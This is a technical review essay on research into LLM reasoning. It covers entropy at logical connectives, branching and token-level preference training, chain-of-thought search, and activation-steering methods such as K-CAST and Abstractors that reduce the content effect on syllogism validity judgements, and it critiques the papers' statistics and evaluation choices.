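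Nor does every uncertain word decide anything. A model split evenly between "thus" and "therefore" has an entropy of 0.69, and probably nothing depends on which it picks. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens did any planning, while many only varied the phrasing. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty exactly. If s is the total probability of all connectives and formatting tokens, then

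H = H(s) + s·H_conn + (1 − s)·H_content

Here H(s) is the uncertainty about whether the next token is a connective, H_conn is the uncertainty about which connective it is if so, and H_content is the uncertainty about which other token it is if not. Suppose s is 0.5, the connective is equally likely to be "so" or "thus", and H_content is only 0.08. The total entropy is 0.69 + 0.35 + 0.04 = 1.08. A position where the model gives two numbers equal probability has a lower entropy, 0.69, yet it is the one where the choice may change the answer.

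But connectives do influence what follows. In a small reasoning model, Papamichalis and Ruane found that the choice of connective carried 1.16 bits of information about the next content token, slightly more than the one bit in a coin toss. Some of that information must reflect grammar, since different words can follow "because" and "therefore", so the figure doesn't show that the connective changes the reasoning.

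### Replacing one connective

Park and Lei (2026) argue in *Where Reasoning Breaks* that connectives are the main weak points in a chain of deductions. They list connectives in ten classes, including causal ("therefore", "because"), contrast ("but", "however") and condition ("if", "unless"). They leave out "and" and "or", which mostly just join phrases.

On ZebraLogic, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had an entropy above 1.0 at 40.9% of its connectives and at 7.1% of other tokens. For Phi-4-mini, a model of about the same size, the figures were 56.8% and 23.0%. But connectives are so rare that they made up only 18–19% of the most uncertain tenth of tokens in each model. A method that acts on connectives alone therefore misses about four-fifths of the places where the model is most unsure.

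Park and Lei then let the model solve each puzzle by greedy decoding, replaced one connective with a random one from their list, and let the model continue. In their version of ZebraLogic, the model answers a multiple-choice question about each puzzle, such as which of six people fits a description. This is easier than filling in the whole grid.

| Before the replacement | After the replacement | Share of puzzles |
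|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 23.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 16.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50.5% |
| Wrong | Right | 9.8% |

The replacement spoiled 41.1% of the correct chains and repaired 16.2% of the wrong ones, so overall accuracy fell from 39.7% to 33.2%. Park and Lei infer that many more connectives derail a chain than correct it. However, some of the gap between the two rates would appear under any disturbance, because the puzzles the model got wrong are harder on average and each question has more wrong options than right ones.

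The 41.1% also needs a control, since changing any word might do similar damage. Park and Lei ran one on the deductive problems in BIG-Bench Hard. Replacing a connective spoiled 22.8% of correct chains, compared with 13.0% for replacing another high-entropy token. However, they replaced connectives with other connectives, which usually still read as English, and the other tokens with random ones, which are often gibberish. Gibberish may be easier for a model to ignore than a misplaced "but".

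### Steering, branching and training at connectives

A better connective might prevent the errors that a bad one can cause in a chain. Park and Lei tried three ways to get better connectives.

The first is a steering vector, which Park and Lei build from gradients. They take passages from OpenThoughts, a public collection of reasoning chains, and treat the connective w that each passage contains as the correct one. For the hidden state h just before it, in the second-to-last layer, they compute

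g = ∇ₕ log P(w | h)

This gradient gives, for each entry of h, how fast the log-probability of w would rise if that entry increased. They scale every gradient to length one, average them into a vector v, and add it with a steering strength of 0.5 when the model reaches a connective:

v = (1/N) Σ gᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖

This is a weak tool for the purpose. The average combines gradients for "therefore" with gradients for "but", so v can make connectives in general more likely but can't favor the one that suits the argument. An average of vectors of length one also has a length of at most one, so the hidden state moves by at most 0.5, which is probably very little for a vector with thousands of entries.

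The second method, branching, tries out several connectives. It starts only when the model's first choice is a connective and at least one other connective is among its twenty likeliest tokens. The model writes 20 more tokens after each candidate c. The program then computes H(c), the average entropy over those tokens, and S(c), the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. It standardises both across the candidates, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and keeps the candidate with the lowest value of

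H̃(c) − S̃(c)

Suppose "therefore" leads to H = 0.5 and S = −0.3, and "but" leads to H = 0.8 and S = −0.6. With two candidates, the standardised values are always −1 and 1, so "therefore" scores −2, "but" scores 2, and the program keeps "therefore". The scores would be practically the same if the differences were a hundredth as large, so the rule picks a word even when the two continuations barely differ.

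The third method trains the model. At a connective in a ZebraLogic training puzzle, Park and Lei try the model's own choice and five random alternatives, and let the model finish the chain from each. If some finish with the right answer and others with a wrong one, they record a preferred connective w₊ and a rejected one w₋. Training then minimises

L = −log σ(β[s(w₊) − s(w₋)])

where s(w) is the log of the new probability of w divided by its original probability, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. This is direct preference optimisation, a common training method, applied to one token instead of a whole response. For example, suppose "but" was the better word and training raises it from 0.2 to 0.4 while "therefore" falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Then s is 0.69 for "but" and −0.69 for "therefore". With β = 1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22.

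Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) had already described preference training on single "pivotal" tokens. The method finds these tokens by estimating the chance of success after each token. Park and Lei, by contrast, judge each connective by a single greedy continuation. Since one random swap can change the outcome of a quarter of the puzzles, some of the preferences they record must be due to chance.

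### What the three methods gained

Park and Lei tested the methods on four models. RuleBERT tests reasoning from rules, and LogiQA 2.0 tests recognizing whether a conclusion follows from a passage. Each question in these two tests has two possible answers. The last column is the unweighted average of the other five.

| Model and method | ZebraLogic | BIG-Bench Hard (deductive) | RuleBERT | LogiQA 2.0 | PrOntoQA | Average |
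|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, greedy | 38.8 | 75.3 | 60.3 | 55.2 | 90.0 | 63.9 |
| with steering | 39.0 | 75.5 | 62.0 | 55.5 | 90.2 | 64.4 |
| with branching | 42.0 | 74.7 | 63.4 | 56.8 | 90.2 | 65.4 |
| with training | 40.4 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 56.0 | 90.4 | 64.7 |
| Phi-4-mini, greedy | 38.8 | 67.3 | 50.3 | 57.7 | 93.6 | 61.5 |
| with steering | 39.6 | 68.8 | 50.8 | 58.3 | 94.2 | 62.3 |
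| with branching | 39.6 | 69.1 | 51.9 | 57.0 | 94.8 | 62.5 |
| with training | 38.6 | 67.2 | 50.7 | 59.4 | 96.6 | 62.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B, greedy | 53.2 | 87.5 | 58.2 | 59.2 | 99.0 | 71.4 |
| with steering | 53.2 | 87.8 | 59.0 | 59.4 | 99.0 | 71.7 |
| with branching | 52.4 | 87.4 | 57.0 | 58.5 | 98.8 | 70.8 |
| with training | 55.6 | 86.4 | 57.3 | 59.5 | 99.2 | 71.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, greedy | 60.8 | 70.2 | 41.6 | 47.8 | 97.8 | 63.6 |
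| with steering | 60.2 | 88.7 | 41.4 | 47.0 | 97.8 | 67.0 |
| with branching | 60.4 | 92.5 | 43.2 | 43.6 | 96.0 | 67.1 |
| with training | 58.4 | 86.4 | 43.7 | 45.7 | 97.6 | 66.4 |

The best result for branching on ZebraLogic is a rise from 38.8% to 42.0% in the smaller Gemma, a net gain of 16 puzzles out of 500. Steering gained one puzzle. Suppose that branching changed the outcome of about 130 puzzles, as many as the random replacement did. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, a net gain of at least 16 would occur by chance about one time in ten. Branching probably changed fewer outcomes than that, which would make luck a less likely explanation, but Park and Lei do not give the number.

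Branching lowered the larger Gemma's accuracy on all five tests, though mostly by less than a point. Training gave that model its best ZebraLogic score, 55.6%, but lowered its scores on BIG-Bench Hard and RuleBERT by about a point each. Phi-4-mini solved one fewer ZebraLogic puzzle after training, even though the training pairs came from that benchmark. Its largest gain from training was on PrOntoQA. Combining the two methods doesn't reliably produce larger gains. The smaller Gemma scored 39.2% on ZebraLogic with both, lower than with either method alone.

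Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the only reasoning model of the four, appears to gain the most, but its entire average gain comes from BIG-Bench Hard, where every method added 16 to 22 points. Beam search, a standard decoding method that keeps several of the most probable texts in parallel and does not involve connectives, produced a gain in the same range. On the other four tests, all three methods lowered the model's average. Its greedy scores on RuleBERT and LogiQA were below 50%, worse than tossing a coin. Many of its answers were probably unfinished or in the wrong format, and on BIG-Bench Hard almost any change to decoding may have fixed that.

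### Better logic or a luckier path

Replacing a connective with another of the same class, such as "but" with "however", made 21.7% of correct chains incorrect, compared with 22.8% for a random connective. This suggests that most of the damage comes from replacing the word the model generated, and little from changing the logical relation. Park and Lei argue that connectives set the logical relation between steps, so correcting the connective corrects the logic. If so, a replacement from the same class should have done little harm.

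That conclusion isn't quite safe, because the classes are broad. The causal class contains both "therefore", which introduces a conclusion, and "because", which introduces a reason. "If" and "unless" are in one class, and so are "before" and "after". Swapping words within a class can therefore reverse the meaning of a step. Swapping only true synonyms would settle the question.

Park and Lei cite the wrong chains that a swap repaired as evidence for their view. Replacing a causal connective with one that introduces an example repaired 38.6% of wrong chains, and replacing it with a contrast connective repaired 26.9%. But these are the best of many possible pairs of classes, and "for example" is seldom the logically correct replacement for "therefore". It may help because the model then works through a case before it reaches a conclusion. Prompting the model to consider more cases is useful,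 but it isn't the same as choosing the valid inference.

The rule for choosing a branch favours probable text, whether or not the reasoning is valid. After the invalid "Therefore, Tweety is a bird", a model could write 20 very confident tokens about eggs and feathers. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) notes that some low-entropy tokens are overconfident errors. Beam search also favours probable text, and it lowered the ZebraLogic scores of all four models by 1.4 to 7.0 points.

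Confidence is still some guide to correctness. *ERR+* (2026) reports that entropy falls more sharply over correct chains than over incorrect ones. In a separate check, Park and Lei's score picked the connective that had led to the right answer 73.4% of the time for Gemma and 69.1% for Phi-4-mini. They do not report how often the model's own first choice would have been right, so it is hard to tell how much the look-ahead adds. Training made Gemma more certain at connectives, but under greedy decoding this changes the chain only if a different token becomes the most likely.

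The comparison with self-consistency somewhat favors the new methods, because Park and Lei compare five sampled chains with whichever of their methods did best on each test, which nobody could know in advance. Chosen this way, the new methods score 65.7% against 65.2% for self-consistency on the smaller Gemma, and 63.3% against 63.8% on Phi-4-mini. If the same method is used for every test, branching still reaches 65.4% on Gemma, while the best single method on Phi-4-mini reaches 62.5%.

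Whatever the reason branching works, it can substitute for self-consistency, which samples several chains, and it uses less computation, at least on Gemma. There, branching processed 1.18 times as many tokens as greedy decoding and took 1.45 times as long, whereas self-consistency needed 2.90 times the tokens and 2.80 times the time.

### Searching over the first word of each step

In *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search*, Ling, Huang and colleagues (2026) intervene at the blank line where a reasoning model usually begins a new step, whether or not a connective comes next. In their first experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the first token of each step and a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the rest. The large model wrote only 2.9% of the tokens, yet average accuracy rose by 6.2%. Ling and colleagues conclude that the small model can carry out steps well enough but is poor at choosing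 which kind to take.

They add that the large model supplied direction rather than facts, since its most common tokens were words like "So" and "Wait". But the twenty most common tokens made up only 59% of what it wrote and included "Option" and "Simplify", so some of its help may have been more specific.

Running a large model alongside a small one is expensive, so Ling and colleagues trained two small scorers to replace it. At each blank line their program considers twelve opening words, such as "So", "Wait" and "Alternatively", and a few formatting marks. It gives each opening o the score

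score(o) = potential(o) + λ·progress(o), with λ = 1

The potential scorer imitates a larger model's preferences among the openings. The progress scorer estimates how much of the chain would be complete after the opening. In its training data, token 300 of a 1,000-token chain counts as 0.3. The program then picks an opening at random, favouring those with higher scores. (Methods that score whole steps apply the same idea on a larger scale.)

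Average accuracy across four tests rose by 4.0 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 3.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter one, and chains became about 22% shorter. The 7-billion-parameter model improved most on AMC23, a set of competition problems, where its accuracy rose from 45.0% to 52.5%. All the single-run scores on AMC23 are multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests that the test has 40 problems and that the model solved three more.

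Part of the improvement may come from shorter chains being more likely to reach an answer within the main experiments' cap of 4,096 tokens. On the harder OlympiadBench, ordinary chains averaged 8,765 tokens, so the cap must have been higher. There the search halved the length but raised accuracy only from 51.3% to 52.2%. Removing the progress scorer made chains longer and raised accuracy slightly, to 53.0%, while removing the potential scorer lowered it to 48.7%. The accuracy gain therefore came from the potential scorer, which imitates a larger model's choices, and the progress scorer mainly saved tokens.

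Ling and colleagues also tried choosing the first word of every step at random from eight common ones, which lowered average accuracy by 3.0 points for the smaller model and 4.3 for the larger. In Park and Lei's experiment, a single random connective lowered the ZebraLogic score by 6.5 points. The tests differ, and Ling and colleagues used only sensible openings, but their smaller drops fit the evidence that reasoning models often abandon or repair a bad step. This should reduce both the lasting harm from a badly chosen word and the benefit from a well-chosen one.

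The benefit also seems to shrink as models grow. On grade-school problems, 9.12% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's results from random openings were both more accurate and shorter than its usual output. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the share was 1.30%.

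## Steering hidden states to separate validity from plausibility

A model may accept an invalid inference because its conclusion is true, and choosing a better connective does not help with this. Researchers have tried to remove this content effect by changing the model's hidden states. They mostly use syllogisms, whose validity depends only on their form, so the content can vary freely.

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) asked ten models whether conclusions followed from their premises. The table shows an example of each kind of syllogism they used and the share of that kind that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 judged correctly when it had to answer in one word.

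| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All Labradors are canines. All Labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. (100%) | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. (60.9%) |
| Invalid | No canines are cats. No dogs are cats. So some dogs are canines. (67.5%) | All dogs are Labradors. Some Labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. (98.0%) |

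The two valid syllogisms have the same form: all A are B, all A are C, so some C are B. (Syllogistic logic assumes that there is at least one A.) Qwen accepted every valid argument with a true conclusion but rejected about two in five valid arguments with a false conclusion.

People make similar mistakes. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1983 experiment in which participants accepted invalid syllogisms about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable. Lampinen and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT-3.5 and several Google models. When the conclusion was unbelievable, the answers of people and most of the models depended more on whether the argument was valid.

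Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the content effect as

CE = ½[(A_VP − A_VI) + (A_II − A_IP)]

Each A is the accuracy on one kind of argument. The first letter stands for valid or invalid, and the second for plausible or implausible. A model that ignores plausibility scores 0, and one that judges by plausibility alone scores 100. Qwen scores ½[(100 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)], or 34.8 points.

### Overlapping directions

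To find out where the confusion comes from, Bertolazzi and colleagues computed a validity direction for each layer. They took the hidden state at the last token before the answer, averaged it over the arguments the model called valid, and subtracted the average over those it called invalid. They built a plausibility direction in the same way from single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", which the model had to call true or false. Both directions are based on the model's own answers, so the validity direction reflects which arguments the model judges valid, even when it is wrong.

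The two directions were similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models the paper examines most closely. As controls, the researchers built directions for harmful versus harmless requests and for broader versus narrower terms. The cosine similarity of these directions to the validity direction always fell between −0.17 and 0.17.

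To test for a causal link, the researchers applied the plausibility vector while the model judged validity. They added the vector when the model's original answer was "invalid" and subtracted it when the answer was "valid", so the steering always pushed against the original answer. In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where the vector for one of the two concepts reversed more than three-quarters of the judgements about the other. In the tenth, a small Qwen 3 model, the highest share reversed was about half.

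This shows that the model's verdicts on truth and on validity share some processing near the output. It is weaker evidence that the model confuses the two concepts, because "true" and "valid" both express approval, and the vectors may share only a general direction for approval. The controls do not settle this, because "harmless" is favourable but doesn't mean that anything is correct, and a broader term is no more approving than a narrower one.

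Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect was about 5.6 points larger for each 0.1 increase in similarity between the validity and plausibility directions. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the directions remained as similar, but the content effect was about 19 points smaller at a given similarity. Similarity alone is therefore not enough to produce the content effect. In Qwen 2.5, the hidden states were farther from the boundary between "valid" and "invalid" after written reasoning, so plausibility may seldom have shifted them enough to cross it.

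Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They averaged the hidden states over all the validity questions (μ_V) and over all the true-or-false questions (μ_P), and steered with the difference:

h ← h + 1.5(μ_V − μ_P)

Steering reduced the content effect of Qwen 2.5 32B from 34.8 to 7.2 points, while its accuracy barely changed, from 81.6% to 82.2%. For Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 21.3 to 4.3 points and accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. The 96.7% may be a copying error, because the paper's main table gives the same figure for this model with a written chain. The researchers chose the layer for each model after seeing the results, so these are best cases. The vector also contains everything else that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, including the instruction to judge validity, so it may work partly as a stronger reminder of the task.

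### A fixed steering vector

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the larger experiment in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. They filled 27 syllogistic schemes with nouns from WordNet, a database that records which categories contain which. This gave about 16,000 arguments. They used 2,400 of these to build the vectors and 2,400 for testing.

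The researchers first trained probes at every layer to predict validity and plausibility. The probes did best about three-quarters of the way through the network, so they steered there, at the last token of the question. Following the basic recipe, they subtracted the mean state before wrong verdicts from the mean state before correct ones to get the steering vector v, then added v with strength α.

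Their measure of the content effect differs from that of Bertolazzi and colleagues. It averages two gaps, which the rules of a later competition by the same group at SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing contests, define as follows:

plausibility gap = ½(|A_VP − A_VI| + |A_IP − A_II|)

label gap = ½(|A_VP − A_IP| + |A_VI − A_II|)

CE = ½(plausibility gap + label gap)

The label gap measures a model's preference for one of the two answers. A model that always answers "valid" ignores plausibility, yet its label gap is 100 and its content effect is 50. The content effect can therefore fall because the model has become less prone to say "valid", even if plausibility affects its answers as much as before.

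These are the results for prompts without worked examples:

| Model | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, steered | Content effect, unsteered | Content effect, steered | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% | 73.6% | 44.0 | 6.4 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 17.5 | 17.5 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 85.1% | 30.8 | 14.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 73.3% | 74.1% | 32.4 | 20.8 | 1.8 |
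| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0% | 83.3% | 8.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 75.7% | 77.8% | 14.4 | 12.9 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 85.3% | 85.3% | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.9% | 89.9% | 5.4 | 1.0 | −1.5 |

Steering improved Llama 3.1 8B on both measures. It nearly eliminated Gemma 2 9B's content effect but lowered its accuracy by 1.7 points. For the two 3-billion-parameter models, no steering strength did better than the unsteered model.

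In the last column, the best results for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 7B come from negative strengths, which subtract v. This is odd because subtracting v should make a model worse if v represents sound judgement. When Valentino and colleagues examined the two unresponsive models more closely, they found that a negative α generally raised accuracy on valid arguments and a positive α generally raised it on invalid ones. In those models, at least, the vector mostly shifted the answer toward "valid" or "invalid", depending on the sign of α.

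The recipe makes this likely, because correct and wrong verdicts differ in more than correctness. Suppose a model sees 100 valid and 100 invalid arguments, and accepts 95 of the valid ones and 45 of the invalid ones. The answer "invalid" then makes up 37% of its correct verdicts but only 10% of its wrong ones, so v includes a push toward "invalid". Valid arguments also account for 63% of the correct verdicts but only 10% of the wrong ones, which may push the other way. Which effect is stronger will depend on the model's mistakes, which may be why the best sign varied.

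A constant push can still raise accuracy. Suppose a model in effect gives each argument a score and accepts it if the score is above zero. Two valid arguments score 6 and 4, and two invalid ones score 1 and −2, so the model judges three correctly. Subtracting 2 from every score makes it judge all four correctly. This has the same effect as raising the threshold to 2, and the model is no better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. The correction would still be useful, though the improvement would depend on the mix of questions.

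### Transfer and side effects

To check whether steering damaged the models' ordinary use of language, Valentino and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. On English web text, steering raised perplexity by 2.0% for Llama 3.2 1B, 4.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 8.6% for Gemma 2 9B. Gemma also had the largest increase on Chinese text, at 12.3%.

On PrOntoQA, whose questions require several steps of deduction, Llama's score rose from 49.6% to 53.6% and Qwen's from 53.6% to 56.4%, while Gemma's fell from 62.2% to 52.2%. All the scores are multiples of 0.2, which suggests that the test had 500 questions. A score near 50% would then have a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the two gains could be noise, but Gemma's loss is too large for that. On RuleBreakers, which tests whether models can distinguish logical entailment from factually acceptable inference,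 Gemma's score fell by 6.4 points, Llama's fell by 1.6 and Qwen's did not change.

The researchers computed the vector with one prompt and tested it with paraphrases. The overall benefit largely remained, although the best steering strength shifted somewhat.

### How the strength was chosen and scored

Valentino and colleagues varied α between −3 and 3 and reported the value that did best. They describe no separate set of examples for choosing α, so they appear to have chosen it on the test questions. Since α = 0 was one of the options, the steered model could never score worse than the unsteered one. This matters little for Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy gain of nearly 7 points is far larger than chance variation on 2,400 questions. It matters more for the smallest content effects, because choosing the best α favours values that are low by chance.

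The score used to pick the winner makes this worse, because it divides accuracy by the content effect. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 85.00% to 83.27%, but its content effect fell from 8.46 to 1.92, so its score rose from 10.0 to 43.4. The paper counts this as a 332% improvement. With four worked examples in the prompt, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 40.6% to 30.7%, which also counted as an improvement because the content effect fell proportionally more, from 20.3 to 14.8.

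When the content effect is close to zero, the ratio mostly measures noise. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, worked out what an unbiased model would score. Even if its true accuracy is the same on all four kinds of argument, the measured accuracies will differ a little, and taking absolute values turns these differences into a positive content effect. With N arguments of each kind and accuracy a, its expected size is about

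200√(a(1 − a)/(πN))

If the 2,400 test questions divide evenly, N is 600, and an unbiased model with 90% accuracy should show an average content effect of about 1.4. The steered Qwen 2.5 7B scored only 0.96, so steering does seem to have removed nearly all of its measurable bias. But the difference between its ratio of 94 and the ratio of about 65 for a content effect of 1.4 is not meaningful.

The competition used a logarithm to soften the division by the content effect (CE), scoring entries as accuracy/(1 + ln(1 + CE)). Kartáč and colleagues found that changing one answer among 1,000 could still lower a nearly perfect system's score by more than 15 points out of 100. On the English task, which had only 191 test questions, only four entries had a content effect clearly larger than an unbiased model's. Reporting accuracy and the two gaps separately would avoid the problem.

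### Letting a gate set the sign

A negative α helped with valid arguments and a positive α helped with invalid ones, so Valentino and colleagues chose the sign separately for each question. They adapted conditional activation steering (CAST), which other researchers had developed to switch steering on only for certain inputs. According to *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), the original CAST decides once whether to steer, and if it does, steering stays on for the whole output.

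In the adapted version, the researchers average the training states of valid arguments into a vector c₊ and those of invalid arguments into c₋. They compare a new state h with both:

use −α if |cos(h, c₊)| > |cos(h, c₋)|, and +α otherwise

Averaging loses detail, so they also introduced K-CAST, which keeps every training state. It finds the k states most similar to h, each labelled y = +1 for valid or y = −1 for invalid, and takes a majority vote:

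ŷ = sign(Σ yⱼ)

h ← h − ŷαv

For example, if three of the five nearest neighbours are valid and two are invalid, the labels add up to +1. The program then subtracts αv, which pushes the model toward "valid".

K-CAST raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 77.8% to 92.6% and lowered its content effect from 17.5 to 4.0. CAST raised accuracy only to 81.0% and lowered the content effect only to 15.7. On Qwen 2.5 3B, neither method changed accuracy by more than 0.6 points, and CAST lowered the content effect more than K-CAST did, from 7.1 to 4.4.

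However, the gate already answers the test question by predicting whether the argument is valid, and the program then steers the model toward that prediction, ŷ. If the gate is right 95% of the time and the steering is strong enough to decide the answer, the steered model will also be right 95% of the time, but so would a program that simply printed ŷ. Steering adds something only if the steered model is more accurate than the gate, for instance because the model can still answer correctly when the gate is wrong. Valentino and colleagues do not compare the steered model's accuracy with the gate's.

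A gate on its own could probably classify validity very well. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict validity from the hidden states of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The classifiers were right about 95% of the time in English, more often than any of the steered models in the earlier paper, though the comparison is only rough because the models and data differ. A gate's task may be easy if its nearest neighbours are syllogisms of the same form with different nouns. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect score on the competition's English task with a program that extracts the form of each syllogism and looks it up among the 24 valid ones.

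Gates are more useful when they detect something other than the answer the model has to give, such as whether a question resembles the target task. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) added a nearest-neighbour gate to four methods for making Llama 3.1 8B more truthful, so that they steered only suitable inputs. With the gate, accuracy on grade-school maths stayed between 47.3% and 49.5%, close to the unsteered 48.7%, but scores on the truthfulness test fell by 1.8 to 4.5 points.

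Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, show that applying a steering vector only to selected questions can hide the errors it causes on others. Their main model, Llama 3.2 1B, never recognised a contradiction. For example, it accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice. They built a vector from the model's successes and failures and used a perfect gate, applying the vector only to questions they already knew to be contradictions. Accuracy on these questions rose to 100%. Without the gate, they tested the vector on rules the model had mastered, such as inferring that if Alice is a friend of Bob, then Bob is a friend of Alice. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model now called most of these inferences contradictions too. With the same perfect gate, increasing the score of the word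 "contradiction" in the output worked just as well as steering.

The paper's text states that no steering strength repaired the failures without damaging the rest, but one of its tables contradicts this, showing perfect accuracy at three lower strengths. The fall to 40.4% is therefore well supported only at the strength Yuan and Vlachos chose. They also supplied the right answer, whereas K-CAST has to predict validity, so their result does not prove that K-CAST works in the same way. It does show why a gated method should be compared with its gate alone. *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Cho and Kweon, 2026), an independent test, found that conditional steering failed on logical fallacies and helped with syllogisms only under narrow conditions.

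### Learned Abstractors

Maraia and colleagues replace the fixed vector with a small trained network, the Abstractor, which calculates a different target for each argument. They aim to make the hidden state for "All flowers need water" more like the state for "All X need Y", which has no content to mislead the model.

They paired 2,780 English syllogisms with abstract versions and recorded the model's state at the last token of each. They then trained one Abstractor for each of five or six middle layers. Given the state for an ordinary syllogism, it predicts a direction d̂ and a length m̂ for the corresponding abstract state. Training minimises

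L = [1 − cos(d̂, d⁺)] + 0.75·max(0, cos(d̂, d⁻) − 0.2) + (m̂ − m⁺)²

Here d⁺ and m⁺ are the direction and length of the state for an abstract syllogism with the same validity, and d⁻ is the direction for one with the opposite validity. The first term pulls the prediction toward d⁺, the second pushes it away from d⁻, and the third brings its length closer to m⁺. The target state comes from the syllogism's own abstract version if the model judged that version correctly, and otherwise from the closest suitable abstract syllogism that it did judge correctly.

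At test time the model reads the question twice. After the first reading, the Abstractor computes the target â. During the second, the program blends it into the state a at every token of the syllogism:

a ← (1 − α_t)a + α_t â

The weight α_t starts at zero where the syllogism begins and rises steadily to its maximum at the end. A maximum of around 0.4 to 0.6 worked best.

Maraia and colleagues score the results by multiplying accuracy by 1 minus the belief bias. This bias is the gap in accuracy between arguments whose validity and plausibility agree and those where they conflict. For example, a model that gets 95% of the first group right and 65% of the second has an overall accuracy of 80% and a score of 80 × 0.7 = 56. The score cannot exceed the accuracy, however small the bias is.

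The Abstractors raised the average score of six models in English from 58.1 to 97.0. Without further training, they also raised it from 47.8 to 85.6 in six other widely used languages, including Chinese and Russian. In Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, the average rose from 52.0 to 68.4.

These gains are much larger than those from fixed steering, but removing content cannot explain all of them. If the Abstractor only made ordinary syllogisms look abstract, Gemma 2 9B should have scored about 84.0% on them, as it did on abstract syllogisms, but it scored 98.0%. All six models did better on steered ordinary syllogisms than on abstract ones. Maraia and colleagues suggest that the Abstractor reduces noise, but more likely it learned to recognise valid arguments and move each state to the matching side, because its training used the correct labels.

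Another of their experiments supports this reading. When they trained separate Abstractors for valid and invalid arguments and used the true label to choose between them, accuracy was about 100%. They concluded that any remaining errors would come from the classifier that had to replace the true label. They chose a single Abstractor for their main method partly because such classifiers did badly in languages with little training data, where the Abstractor was also weakest.

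Side effects were moderate at the best steering strengths. Perplexity rose by up to about 5%. Stronger steering reduced accuracy on general exam questions, more for factual subjects than for reasoning ones. An Abstractor would therefore have to be switched off for most other tasks.

### Comparison with fine-tuning and written reasoning

Maraia and colleagues compared the Abstractors with fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights on the same labels, and with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The table gives their score for English on one of three splits of the data, except that the unsteered figures are averages over all three.

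| Model | Unsteered | Abstractors | Fine-tuning | Written chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.8 | 95.0 | 98.6 | 81.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.8 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 69.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.2 | 94.8 | 88.1 | 34.3 |

Fine-tuning was slightly better for two of the models and clearly worse for Mistral. An Abstractor's practical advantage is that developers can turn it off to get the original model back, although they could also do this with a fine-tuned model by removing its added weights.

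The comparison understates how well written reasoning works. Maraia and colleagues told the models to be concise and finish within a few sentences, and cut them off at 512 tokens. Unlike the other two methods, the prompt also included no labelled examples. Bertolazzi and colleagues got much better results from written reasoning with Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model that both groups tested. Converted to the score Maraia and colleagues use, their results are about 68 for one-word answers and between 95 and 97 with a written chain. Maraia and colleagues report 72.3 for the unsteered model, 83.1 with a written chain and 97.8 with Abstractors. The two groups' syllogisms are related but not identical, so a difference of one or two points means little. A reasoning model that is allowed to reason properly seems to lose most of its content effect without any steering.

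Most of these experiments steer a one-word verdict rather than a long reasoning chain. In a chain, a model has to choose each inference as well as judge it, and it isn't prompted after every sentence to say whether the last step was valid. Yuan and Vlachos did have their models write some reasoning before the verdict, and they tested steering at each stage separately. The vector corrected all the contradictions that the model had missed when they applied it only at the final label, but none when they applied it only while the model wrote its reasoning.

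## Steering multi-step proofs along a logical direction, and what replication found

Steering only the final verdict cannot improve the proof steps before it, so researchers have also tried steering the model's hidden states throughout the chain. This requires a direction that represents good reasoning in general, and it is not obvious which examples would isolate one.

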